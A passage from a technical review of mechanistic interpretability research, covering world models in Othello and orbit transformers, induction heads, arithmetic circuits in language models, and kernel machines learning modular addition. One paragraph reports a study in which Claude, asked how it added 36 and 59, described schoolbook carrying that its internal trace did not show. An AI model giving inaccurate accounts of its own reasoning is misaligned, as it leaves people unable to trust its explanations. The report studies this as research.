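In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so neighbouring positions started out unrelated. After training, a linear probe recovered only 86% of the variation in each coordinate, and a circular orbit looked like four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from positions this imprecise.

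Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. When their transformers could attend to a long run of past positions, they fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did. When the researchers restricted attention to the most recent positions, the transformers represented forces, as in Newton's account.

An ellipse describes a single planet's orbit compactly and accurately, so a network that doesn't represent forces isn't necessarily relying on heuristics. The changing force laws are better evidence that the original network did rely on them. The new results show that transformers can avoid this failure.

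### Telling a world model from heuristics

A useful test has to distinguish a world model from heuristics that agree with it on the training data. A probe can't do this alone, because many local rules together can also produce activations from which a probe can decode the board. A stronger test compares different histories that lead to the same state. If the network works from the state, it should respond the same way to those histories in every task that depends only on the state. It should also distinguish states that allow the same next symbols but different sequences after that.

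Li and colleagues checked only the next move after flipping a disc in the represented board. Edits could also test whether later play depends on that board. If it does, the flipped disc should affect which discs change colour several moves later, provided that the edit persists.

Unusual sequences are also informative, because they can break the correlations that heuristics rely on. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls a model sound if it continues every valid sequence with a valid symbol whenever one exists. The Othello network isn't sound, since about one in 10,000 of its choices is illegal. These mistakes could come from heuristics or from an imprecise version of a correct algorithm. They would be evidence for heuristics if they were concentrated on boards where the known local rules give wrong answers, and a network built from those rules alone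 should then make the same mistakes.

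## Induction heads: a circuit followed from two-layer models to large ones

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If "red kite" has already appeared in a text and the latest token is "red", the head raises the score of "kite". Elhage and colleagues found such heads in 2021 in two-layer transformers without MLPs. These models were trained on ordinary text rather than on an artificial process like a board game, so researchers could look for the same circuit in full-size language models.

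### How the circuit copies

An attention head decides where to attend by comparing two kinds of vector. If $x_i$ is the running total at position $i$, the head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the current position and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ at every position $j$ up to it. The fraction of attention that goes to position $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{q_i\cdot k_m}},$$

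so the head attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query.

Induction takes two heads in different layers. Suppose the text so far is "the red kite saw the red".

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token there. Each token now carries the label of its predecessor.
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, "red", and its keys from the labels. The best match is "kite", whose label is "red".
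3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit for "kite".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | the | red | **kite** | saw | the | red |
| Label added by the first layer | none | the | **red** | kite | saw | the |

If the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

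Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together is no help on such input, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The researchers also examined the weights. If the account is right, an induction head's matching weights should favour positions whose label is the same as the current token, and its copying weights should raise the score of whatever token it attends to. All the induction heads had both properties to an extreme degree.

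The circuit was slightly more complicated than the original analysis showed, because a software bug had hidden some of the connections between heads. The corrected analysis shows that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens rather than only the previous token.

### Why one layer isn't enough

One-layer transformers can copy too, as 10 of the 12 heads did in the one Elhage and colleagues examined. But in a single layer, a token's key contains no information about the token before it.

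The next token should be "kite" after "red kite blue fox red" and "fox" after "red fox blue kite red". Both sequences contain the same tokens and end with the same one, so a head that scores tokens only by their identity gives the same output for both. Information about position could distinguish these two sequences, but it wouldn't give a general rule, because a repeat can come at any distance.

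A one-layer transformer instead learns a large table of three-token patterns, in which an earlier token makes a particular token more likely to follow the current one. This table is fixed once training ends, whereas the induction rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

### A sudden change early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for these heads in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. They defined an induction head by its behaviour because weights are hard to read in large models with MLPs. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and raise that token's logit.

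"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examines whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which is a model's use of earlier text to improve its later predictions without any change to its weights. The paper measures in-context learning by how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, this difference was less than 0.15 nats, the unit of loss. It then jumped to about 0.4 nats and stayed there, which means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

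The jump came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, or 1 to 3 billion in the smallest models, and induction heads formed in the same period. A one-layer transformer developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning. Like grokking, the jump was abrupt and came in the middle of training, but these models were never trained on the same text twice, so they weren't moving away from memorised examples.

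The changes in individual predictions are also consistent with how induction heads work. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs" and an induction head would predict it again.

The jump and the formation of induction heads may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the jump might mark the point at which layers first begin to build on one another's output. Induction heads would then be one of several circuits that form at that time. For the large models, they also had only about 15 snapshots from all of training, so they couldn't time the two changes precisely.

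### Moving the change and removing the heads

To get better evidence, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the key before it:

$$k_j^{\text{new}} = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Each head learns its own value of $s$ between 0 and 1. The key for "kite" can now contain "red" without an earlier layer, so a single layer should be enough for induction. One-layer transformers with this change showed the jump, and two-layer ones showed it earlier than usual. This makes a coincidence unlikely, at least in small models. The researchers tried the new architecture only with one and two layers, and deeper models can contain other circuits that could also contribute.

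They also removed attention heads one at a time from trained models with up to six layers. In models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. The results for small models with MLPs are harder to interpret because an MLP can process what a head has copied, so removing the head doesn't cleanly measure its own contribution. They had no ablations for the full-size models.

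Their own grading of the evidence reflects these differences.

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Some heads in large models also do more than copy. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model was tested on the same sentence written in English, French and German. As the model read one version, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word. Another head was tested on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines with the same kind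 of pairing. Both heads also passed the test with random tokens.

These heads might use the induction circuit to match meanings instead of exact tokens, in which case one simple mechanism could support quite abstract behaviour. But the researchers picked these examples, and couldn't work out from the weights how the heads did it. The translation head scored only 0.20 for copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally. The researchers guess that later layers process the translation head's output further.

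Another result suggests that the in-context learning score, which compares predictions at the 50th and 500th tokens, misses part of what large models do. After the jump, a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model had about the same score. The large model predicts every token better, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, which the score doesn't cover. Some of this early advantage may come from what the large model learned about the world in training, not from better use of the context.

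### The same behaviour from a different circuit

A head can pass the behavioural test without using the circuit from the two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2. In the example above, an earlier head would attend from the final "red" to the first "red" and copy its position, which is 2. The induction head would then add one and attend to position 3, where "kite" is.

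This works only if the running total contains information about positions, which it does in GPT-2 but not in the models that Olsson and colleagues trained. So models with different architectures can follow the same copying rule through different steps. As with the Clock and the Pizza, whether these count as the same algorithm depends on how abstractly they are described.

### Which heads matter for few-shot learning

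Many people use "in-context learning" in a narrower sense, to mean few-shot learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, a prompt might list several English words with their French translations and end with a new English word. An induction head that only does literal copying can't complete this task, because the right answer may not appear anywhere in the prompt.

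In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task itself (for example, translating into French) rather than a token to copy. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, the largest being a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters.

The two kinds of head were distinct but correlated. Ablations showed that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Induction may therefore help a model develop the mechanism it later uses for few-shot learning, even if induction heads contribute little to few-shot accuracy in the finished model.

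Other tasks still depend heavily on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests language models on artificial token sequences that they must learn to predict from the context. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced the accuracy of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but still better than chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect.

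Olsson and colleagues lacked this kind of causal evidence for larger models, although the evidence here comes from a task where recurring sequences are the main thing to learn. The two studies are compatible if a model uses induction heads to continue patterns of tokens and function vector heads to apply a task to new inputs.

### What recurs across training runs

Later experiments traced the abrupt change to three smaller circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the method they used, called clamping, in which researchers hold chosen activations fixed while a network trains and watch how the rest of the network develops.

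A hypothetical example shows how three parts that improve gradually could produce a sudden change. Suppose copying succeeds only if all three parts work, and each works independently with the same probability. Copying then succeeds 12.5% of the time when that probability is 0.5, and 73% of the time when it is 0.9. If the parts improve steadily, most of the improvement in copying therefore comes late.

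One necessary part of the circuit is a head that attends to the previous token. Trott studied these heads in 36 Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found that when they emerged was more regular than where. A single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to the previous token during training. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 if the models were the same size and 0.95 if they weren't.

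In the smallest models, the heads tended to form in the third layer in some seeds and in the fourth in others. Their positions had little in common across model sizes, except that they tended not to form in the later layers. Someone who has found a previous-token head in one model can therefore predict roughly when another model will develop one, but has to search for its location.

All these models trained on the same text, which might explain some of the agreement in timing. But the heads formed after about 2 billion tokens, close to when induction heads appeared in Olsson and colleagues' models, which had different training data. Trott didn't test whether these heads supply labels to induction heads.

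### A shared core that seems to shrink with scale

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report that a core of shared connections recovers 71.4% of the accuracy of the full copying circuit in Pythia-70m. This figure falls steadily with model size, to 13.7% in Pythia-1.4b, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The decline could easily be taken as evidence that the circuit breaks up in larger models.

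Makou and colleagues studied five Pythia models separately and compared circuits within each one, so the core is not something the different models share. In the literal copying task, each input has five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and the model must produce the sixth. The researchers varied only how common the words were in Pythia's training data, using four frequency ranges and a mixture of all four.

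They found the circuits with an automatic search. It starts with all the connections between attention heads and MLPs, and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the output. They ran the search three times for each of the five conditions on each of the five models, which gave 75 circuits. The core consists of the connections that the search kept in all five conditions.

This requirement is strict if a model has several routes for the same information. Suppose any one of three connections is enough, and each search keeps one of them at random. The chance that all five searches keep the same one is 1 in 81, so the core will usually contain none of the three. The chance that at least three of the five searches keep the same one is 63%.

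Makou and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Including connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model except Pythia-70m, which they left out because it can't do the task reliably (its accuracy was 30–67%, depending on the words). When they repeated the search three times under the same condition in Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of the connections recurred, but each circuit worked about as well on another search's data as on its own.

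The researchers also tested whether connections found in only one condition help that condition specifically. These connections achieved nothing alone. Adding them to the core improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81–97% as much as in their own, so connections found only with rare words help almost as much with common ones. The method can detect a real difference, since it found different circuits for the two rules when the researchers trained small transformers to copy after one cue and answer from memory after another.

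The attention heads were much more stable than the connections. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head were part of the core. The core performed badly because it lacked many of the connections between its parts, and restoring all the outgoing connections of those parts raised its accuracy by 85 percentage points. Judging by the weights, heads with this pattern also read more strongly from earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers do. Elhage and colleagues had found the same kind of connection in two-layer models.

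The fall from 71.4% to 13.7% therefore seems to reflect more interchangeable routes rather than a change of mechanism. The extra routes make larger models harder to study, because each search run finds only one of the many circuits that would work. The result is also narrow, since it comes from a single family of models and mostly from literal copying, the behaviour that defines an induction head. It is not evidence about how much in-context learning these heads explain.

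### Existence and importance

The claim that large models contain the mechanism has held up well. Heads that behave like induction heads appear in models with up to 13 billion parameters, though the evidence about how they are wired comes from smaller models. The circuit has been more robust to changes of seed and scale, on natural text, than most findings about toy networks.

There is good evidence that induction heads explain most in-context learning in small models without MLPs, if in-context learning means the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Olsson and colleagues only hypothesised that the same is true of large models. The evidence now favours function vector heads as the main explanation for few-shot learning in those models.

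The obvious next experiment would be to remove all the induction heads from a large model and measure the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. The result could understate the importance of induction heads, because other heads might take over part of their job. It could also overstate it. The two kinds of head are correlated, so removing every head that passes the copying test could also remove some that matter mainly because they represent the task.

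## Addition in large language models: does the toy algorithm reappear?

Researchers have found induction heads in both small and large models, but all of those models were trained on text. A network trained only on a table of sums has much less in common with a large language model, so addition is a harder test of whether findings from toy models transfer.

A language model might represent numbers as positions on circles, it might add them by combining the angles, and this method might explain its answers, including the wrong ones. These are three separate claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the next.

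Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so there was no obvious reason to expect language models to use circles for it. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add multi-digit whole numbers. The transformer worked on the digits in parallel and used different algorithms for different positions. A language model could have learned something similar.

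### Waves and heuristics

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported that language models represent numbers with periodic features. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the embeddings of whole numbers in the 2024 study contained strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave's period is the number of steps before it repeats, so a wave with period 10 depends only on a number's last digit. According to *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), Zhou and colleagues thought that MLPs use slow waves to estimate the rough size of the answer, while attention layers use fast waves to work out remainders.

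Later that year, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that waves were only part of the mechanism. They studied four language models that had no extra training on arithmetic, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads brought the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the network produced the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce it.

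Each of these neurons follows a simple rule. One fires when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others fire when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, several rules each raise the logit of 158 a little, but no single rule identifies it as the answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule and called the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

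Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, whose training snapshots are public, the rules developed gradually, and the researchers found no earlier mechanism that the rules replaced. In grokking, by contrast, a general method replaces memorised answers.

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. For example, a neuron that fires whenever the first number is even follows a rule and also computes a wave with period 2. As with the local rules in the Othello network, it matters whether some short description generates the whole collection of rules.

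### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed such a description. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. The researchers modelled the activations at the token for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T, \qquad B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big],$$

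with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The fitted matrix $C$ sets the direction and strength of each component. The first entry of $B(a)$ grows steadily and the others go round circles. With a single circle this would be an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use the same word for the version with four.

Adding two numbers means adding their angles on every circle. For 27 + 38, the positions as fractions of a turn are:

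| | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 7/10 | 27/100 |
| 38 | 0 | 3/5 | 8/10 | 38/100 |
| Total, without whole turns | 1/2 | 0 | 5/10 | 65/100 |

The last row is the position of 65. As in modular addition, the faster circles help separate neighbouring numbers, which are only 3.6° apart on the slowest circle. Only the component that grows steadily can distinguish 30 from 130, because all four periods divide 100 and the two numbers therefore share the same position on every circle.

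To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in values for a different number at the first number's token and measured how much this raised the logit of the answer to the new sum. The table gives the effect at the best layer for each kind of replacement.

| Replacement | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| The real activations for the new number | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the steady component | 6.83 |
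| The nine directions in which the activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix therefore preserves most of the information GPT-J uses for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not preserve it, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit any data. Removing the helix's directions hurt addition about as much as removing all the activations at that token.

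The helix misses something in other tasks, since the nine main directions worked better when GPT-J divided by 5 and ignored the remainder, multiplied by 1.5, or solved $x - a = 0$. The representation also changes abruptly at 100, so these results may not hold for three-digit numbers.

### Why the periods are 2, 5 and 10

Periodic features are easy to find. Fu and colleagues found the same ones in transformers, recurrent language models and word embeddings that predate large language models. The periodic pattern appears even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because round numbers are common.

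Embeddings can contain a wave that the model can't use. Suppose a model represented each number by a single value, its last digit plus its number of tens. The average value would rise with the last digit and drop back after each 9, making a wave with period 10. But 5, 14 and 23 would all have the value 5, so the model couldn't recover their last digits from it.

Fu and colleagues therefore also trained linear probes to read a number's remainder from its embedding. They scored the probes from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect accuracy. Among language models with about 300 million parameters, all trained on the same text, the probe for a transformer scored 85 on the last digit. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had an even stronger wave with period 10, but its probe did no better than chance. Giving the LSTM connections that let information skip layers, which transformers already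 have, largely fixed the problem.

The researchers then altered the training text for the transformer in various ways. The waves survived every change, but the last-digit score didn't.

| Training text | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Text cut into pieces of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between sequences | 28.8 |
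| Each number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | About 0 |

A usable representation of a number thus comes partly from the words around it and partly from other numbers nearby. The choice of optimiser (the variant of gradient descent) also affected the score, but the direction of the effect depended on the architecture.

The periods come from decimal notation. Probes predicted remainders well after division by 2, 5 and 10, but were near chance for 3, 7 and 9. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on sums of six-digit numbers in base 15, probes could perfectly read only the remainders for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the waves had arbitrary periods and the probes failed. Fu and colleagues link this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, because 10 and 15 are products of smaller numbers with no common factor and 16 isn't.

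The tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, matters too. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, using tokens of up to three digits. To get each token of the answer correct, the network has to add modulo 1,000 and include any carry from the token to the right. These networks always developed usable periods of 2, 5 and 10.

When each number and each answer fitted into one token, no sum had to wrap around, and the result varied with the optimiser and the seed. With one optimiser, the network grokked with one seed and never generalised with another. With the other optimiser, the networks learned waves that didn't match the decimal system. These experiments are the closest to the toy networks for modular addition, but they didn't reliably produce the representation found in language models.

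Periodic representations of numbers recur widely, but for a different reason than in the toy networks. In addition modulo 113, every frequency works equally well, and which ones a network uses seems to depend on its random starting weights. Language models nearly always use the same periods because they learn from text where numbers are written in base 10.

Fu and colleagues warn that earlier studies, including the one by Nanda and colleagues, inferred too much from wave patterns. The warning is weaker against that study than against work that relies on plots alone, because Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark.

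### From two helices to one

The second claim is about the calculation. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds in four steps.

1. It represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a+b$.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits.

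In some layers, the nine-component helix for $a+b$ fitted the last position's activations better than the 27 directions in which those activations vary most. The researchers then fitted the inputs to the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total, using only linear terms and waves with the helix's periods in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones and held the other neurons constant, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

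Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later concluded that the Clock doesn't arise in practice in the small networks for which it was first proposed. If they are right, it would be odd for language models to use it.

A helix for $a+b$ is consistent with both the Clock and the Pizza, because both produce the full angle of the sum. The Clock multiplies the two numbers' coordinates, while the Pizza doubles the angle of their midpoint. The two algorithms would differ in step 3, but Kantamneni and Tegmark say they couldn't isolate the computation there. They suspect that GPT-J uses trigonometric identities but mention the Pizza as a reason for caution. Their evidence therefore supports addition by angles in a broad sense that includes both algorithms.

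Researchers could also run the experiment that distinguished the two in small transformers on GPT-J. They would keep only one of its circles and check whether the model's accuracy depends on how far apart the numbers being added are.

The helix for $a+b$ had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J and Pythia, although Llama is by far the most accurate of the three. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

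### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=". They built a stand-in for the model in which sparse features, similar to the latents of a sparse autoencoder, replace the MLPs, and then identified which features contributed to the answer.

The trace showed two paths working at the same time. One estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other found the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

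The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. For example, the model used it to predict the year of publication of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore has a general method for adding last digits, which it also uses outside explicit sums.

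When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the units, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. But the trace for that conversation contained the same features as before, so Claude's description is poor evidence of its method. The researchers suggest that the model learns to explain arithmetic from the explanations in its training text, separately from learning to do it.

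The two paths resemble the fast and slow parts of a helix, but the researchers describe the last-digit step as a lookup table. Rotating by tenths of a turn would give the same last digits as a ten-by-ten table. The tracing method may also bias the result towards a table, because it describes activations using features that are rarely active, which could split a continuous circle into separate points. The stand-in also reproduces the model's activations imperfectly. The trace is good evidence that Claude works out the rough size and the last digit separately, but it doesn't show whether the last-digit step is a rotation.

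### Months by ordinary addition

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. It doesn't move round a circle of months, as the toy algorithm would. Questions about months seem the best place to find that algorithm, because they are addition modulo 12 and language models are known to represent the months in a circle.

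They first searched for the directions in the activations that hold the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change each of the first two separately. Just after it, they could no longer do so cleanly, but they could change the answer. The same layer also combined the inputs for weekdays, hours and plain sums. The answer months didn't reliably form a circle at that position until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18.

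Feucht and colleagues then copied the answer's activations from questions about months into plain sums. The activations for 3 and 15 produced different numbers. They should have had the same effect if the model had already worked out the month, since both correspond to March. The model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. The extra 100 is a natural mistake for a circular representation, since these circles can't distinguish 14 from 114. Copying in the other direction also worked. For example, the activations for 6 + 8 led the model to answer "February".

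Llama's mistakes also suggest that it doesn't add months on a 12-month circle. If it did, going past December should be no harder than staying within the year. Llama was right every time the sum was 12 or less, but its accuracy fell to 68% for sums up to 24 and 31% for sums up to 36. Even when it got the month wrong, its activations often held the correct sum. It also did poorly when Feucht and colleagues explicitly asked for modular addition, as in "(a + b) mod 12".

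In layer 18, 28 neurons (0.2% of the MLP) account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while keeping them and removing all the other neurons in that MLP left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum's position on its own circle. Removing the two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even made the model's answers off by one more often.

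This also gives some evidence about the step that was missing for GPT-J. Llama's neurons are gated, meaning each computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one sum that varied with the starting point and another that varied with the number to add. For instance, one neuron multiplied two signals, one for hours divisible by 5 and one for additions of 1, 6, 11 and so on.

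These neurons can therefore multiply a function of one input by a function of the other, as the Clock requires. The argument against the Clock in small networks concerned ReLU neurons, which can't multiply inputs directly, so both findings may be right. But the separation was missing for plain sums, where all 28 neurons mixed the two inputs in both parts. Feucht and colleagues also didn't test for the Pizza.

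The second claim is therefore partly right. Like the toy networks, Llama adds on several circles at once and combines the results. But on the one kind of question that matches the toy task, it uses the circles of ordinary decimal addition and needs an extra step to wrap around.

The researchers didn't work out how that extra step operates. They studied only additions in one model, so they didn't test questions such as "four months before July". The numbering of weekdays was also inconsistent. To predict the effect of copying between weekdays and sums, they had to number Monday as 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0.

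### Wrong answers

A complete explanation should also account for a model's mistakes. When GPT-J answered a sum with a wrong number, that number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. On the helix, an error of 10 leaves the positions on the three fastest circles unchanged and moves the position on the slowest by only a tenth of a turn.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too low were not especially common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, which suggests that GPT-J wasn't failing to carry. The fault seems to lie in step 4, where the model turns the helix into logits. The logits have a strong wave with period 10, so they favour the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer as well as the answer itself. They also tilt towards smaller numbers, which explains why answers that are too low are more common.

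Language models make different mistakes in multiplication than in addition. In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues reported testing five small language models on 16,991 products, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. They first tried Wen and colleagues' (2026) explanation of errors in long additions, in which noise pushes a carry over a boundary and makes a digit wrong by 1. For products of two-digit numbers, this explanation predicted the error rates less well than assuming a constant rate.

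They also found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one (both odd or both even) in 92.7% of cases. Random wrong digits would match 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the right one. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by 1 instead.

This suggests that the model keeps track of odd and even separately from the exact digit, as a wave with period 2 would allow. But Bolton and colleagues looked only at answers, not at activations. Two other Qwen models showed the pattern more weakly, at 69.5% and 67.9%. The Llama and Gemma models didn't show it at all, but they also made far more mistakes, which may have hidden it. Accuracy doesn't explain the whole difference, though, since the smaller Qwen3.5 model was more accurate than Qwen3.5-2B but showed the pattern more weakly.

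The evidence therefore doesn't establish the third claim, that the toy algorithm explains the whole behaviour. The best evidence covers sums of two numbers up to about 100, in models released in 2024 or earlier that had to answer in a single step. Models now often write out their working for longer calculations or use a calculator, and these experiments don't address either. Even within that range, nobody has shown that the helix or the heuristics can predict which sums a model will get wrong.

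## Solutions found without ordinary training: evolved networks, kernel machines and brains

All the networks described so far learned by gradient descent, so any agreement between them could come from the training method rather than the task. Researchers have also studied systems that reached their solutions in other ways: kernel machines, networks that people evolved by choosing pictures, and animal brains.

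### Modular addition without neurons

A kernel machine predicts by comparison. It keeps its training examples $x_j$, measures how similar a new input $x$ is to each of them, and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, k(x, x_j).$$

The function $k$ is the similarity measure, or kernel. Linear algebra gives, in one step, the weights $\alpha_j$ that fit every training example exactly. The method uses no neurons, random starting weights or gradient descent.

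An ordinary kernel machine is bad at modular addition. Suppose the inputs are one-hot, and the similarity of two pairs is the square of the number of positions in which they match. Then (3, 5), which sums to 8, has a similarity of 1 with (3, 4) and (2, 5), which sum to 7. It has a similarity of 0 with (2, 6) and (4, 4), which also sum to 8. Two different pairs with the same sum never match in either position, so the most useful examples always have a similarity of 0.

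Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, used a method called a Recursive Feature Machine, which repeatedly improves the similarity measure.

1. It fits a kernel machine exactly to the training pairs.
2. At each training pair, it calculates how much the outputs change when each input entry changes slightly. It multiplies these sensitivities together two at a time and averages them over the training pairs. The result is a matrix with a row and a column for every input entry.
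3. It takes the square root of this matrix, $M$, and changes the similarity measure to (for example) $k(x,x') = (x^{\top}Mx')^2$. Then it goes back to step 1.

With modulus 61, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for about the first eight rounds, then rose quickly to 100%. The training loss was zero in every round, so it did not reflect the change. The loss on unseen pairs was also flat at first. The method generalised with the same delay on subtraction, multiplication and division.

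The matrix $M$ improved steadily all the while. In the block that relates the first number to the second, stripes appeared, as all the entries along each diagonal became equal. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. For modulus 3 it looks like this:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} c_0 & c_1 & c_2\\ c_2 & c_0 & c_1\\ c_1 & c_2 & c_0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The stripes can also run the other way. A measure of their unevenness fell almost linearly over the first ten rounds. Like the restricted loss that Nanda and colleagues used for their transformer, it showed progress that accuracy didn't.

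Stripes are closely related to waves. If $\omega = e^{2\pi i/p}$, a wave of frequency $k$ has the value $\omega^{kj}$ at the number $j$. Multiplying it by row $r$ of a circulant matrix gives

$$\sum_j c_{j-r}\,\omega^{kj} = \omega^{kr}\sum_m c_m\,\omega^{km}.$$

The last sum doesn't depend on $r$, so the result is the same wave at a different strength. A circulant matrix therefore changes only the strength of each wave that makes up its input.

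Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices computes exactly the same scores as the rotation algorithm does when it uses every frequency. The proof covers modular subtraction, and the argument for addition is nearly identical. But the proof assumes the complete table and a separate, hand-chosen matrix for each answer, whereas the actual method learns one matrix from part of the table, so the evidence for the actual method is experimental. When the researchers transformed the inputs with a random circulant matrix, a standard kernel machine learned addition and multiplication without further rounds, and did better than the method that learns the stripes from data. So the stripes seem to be enough, whatever values they contain.

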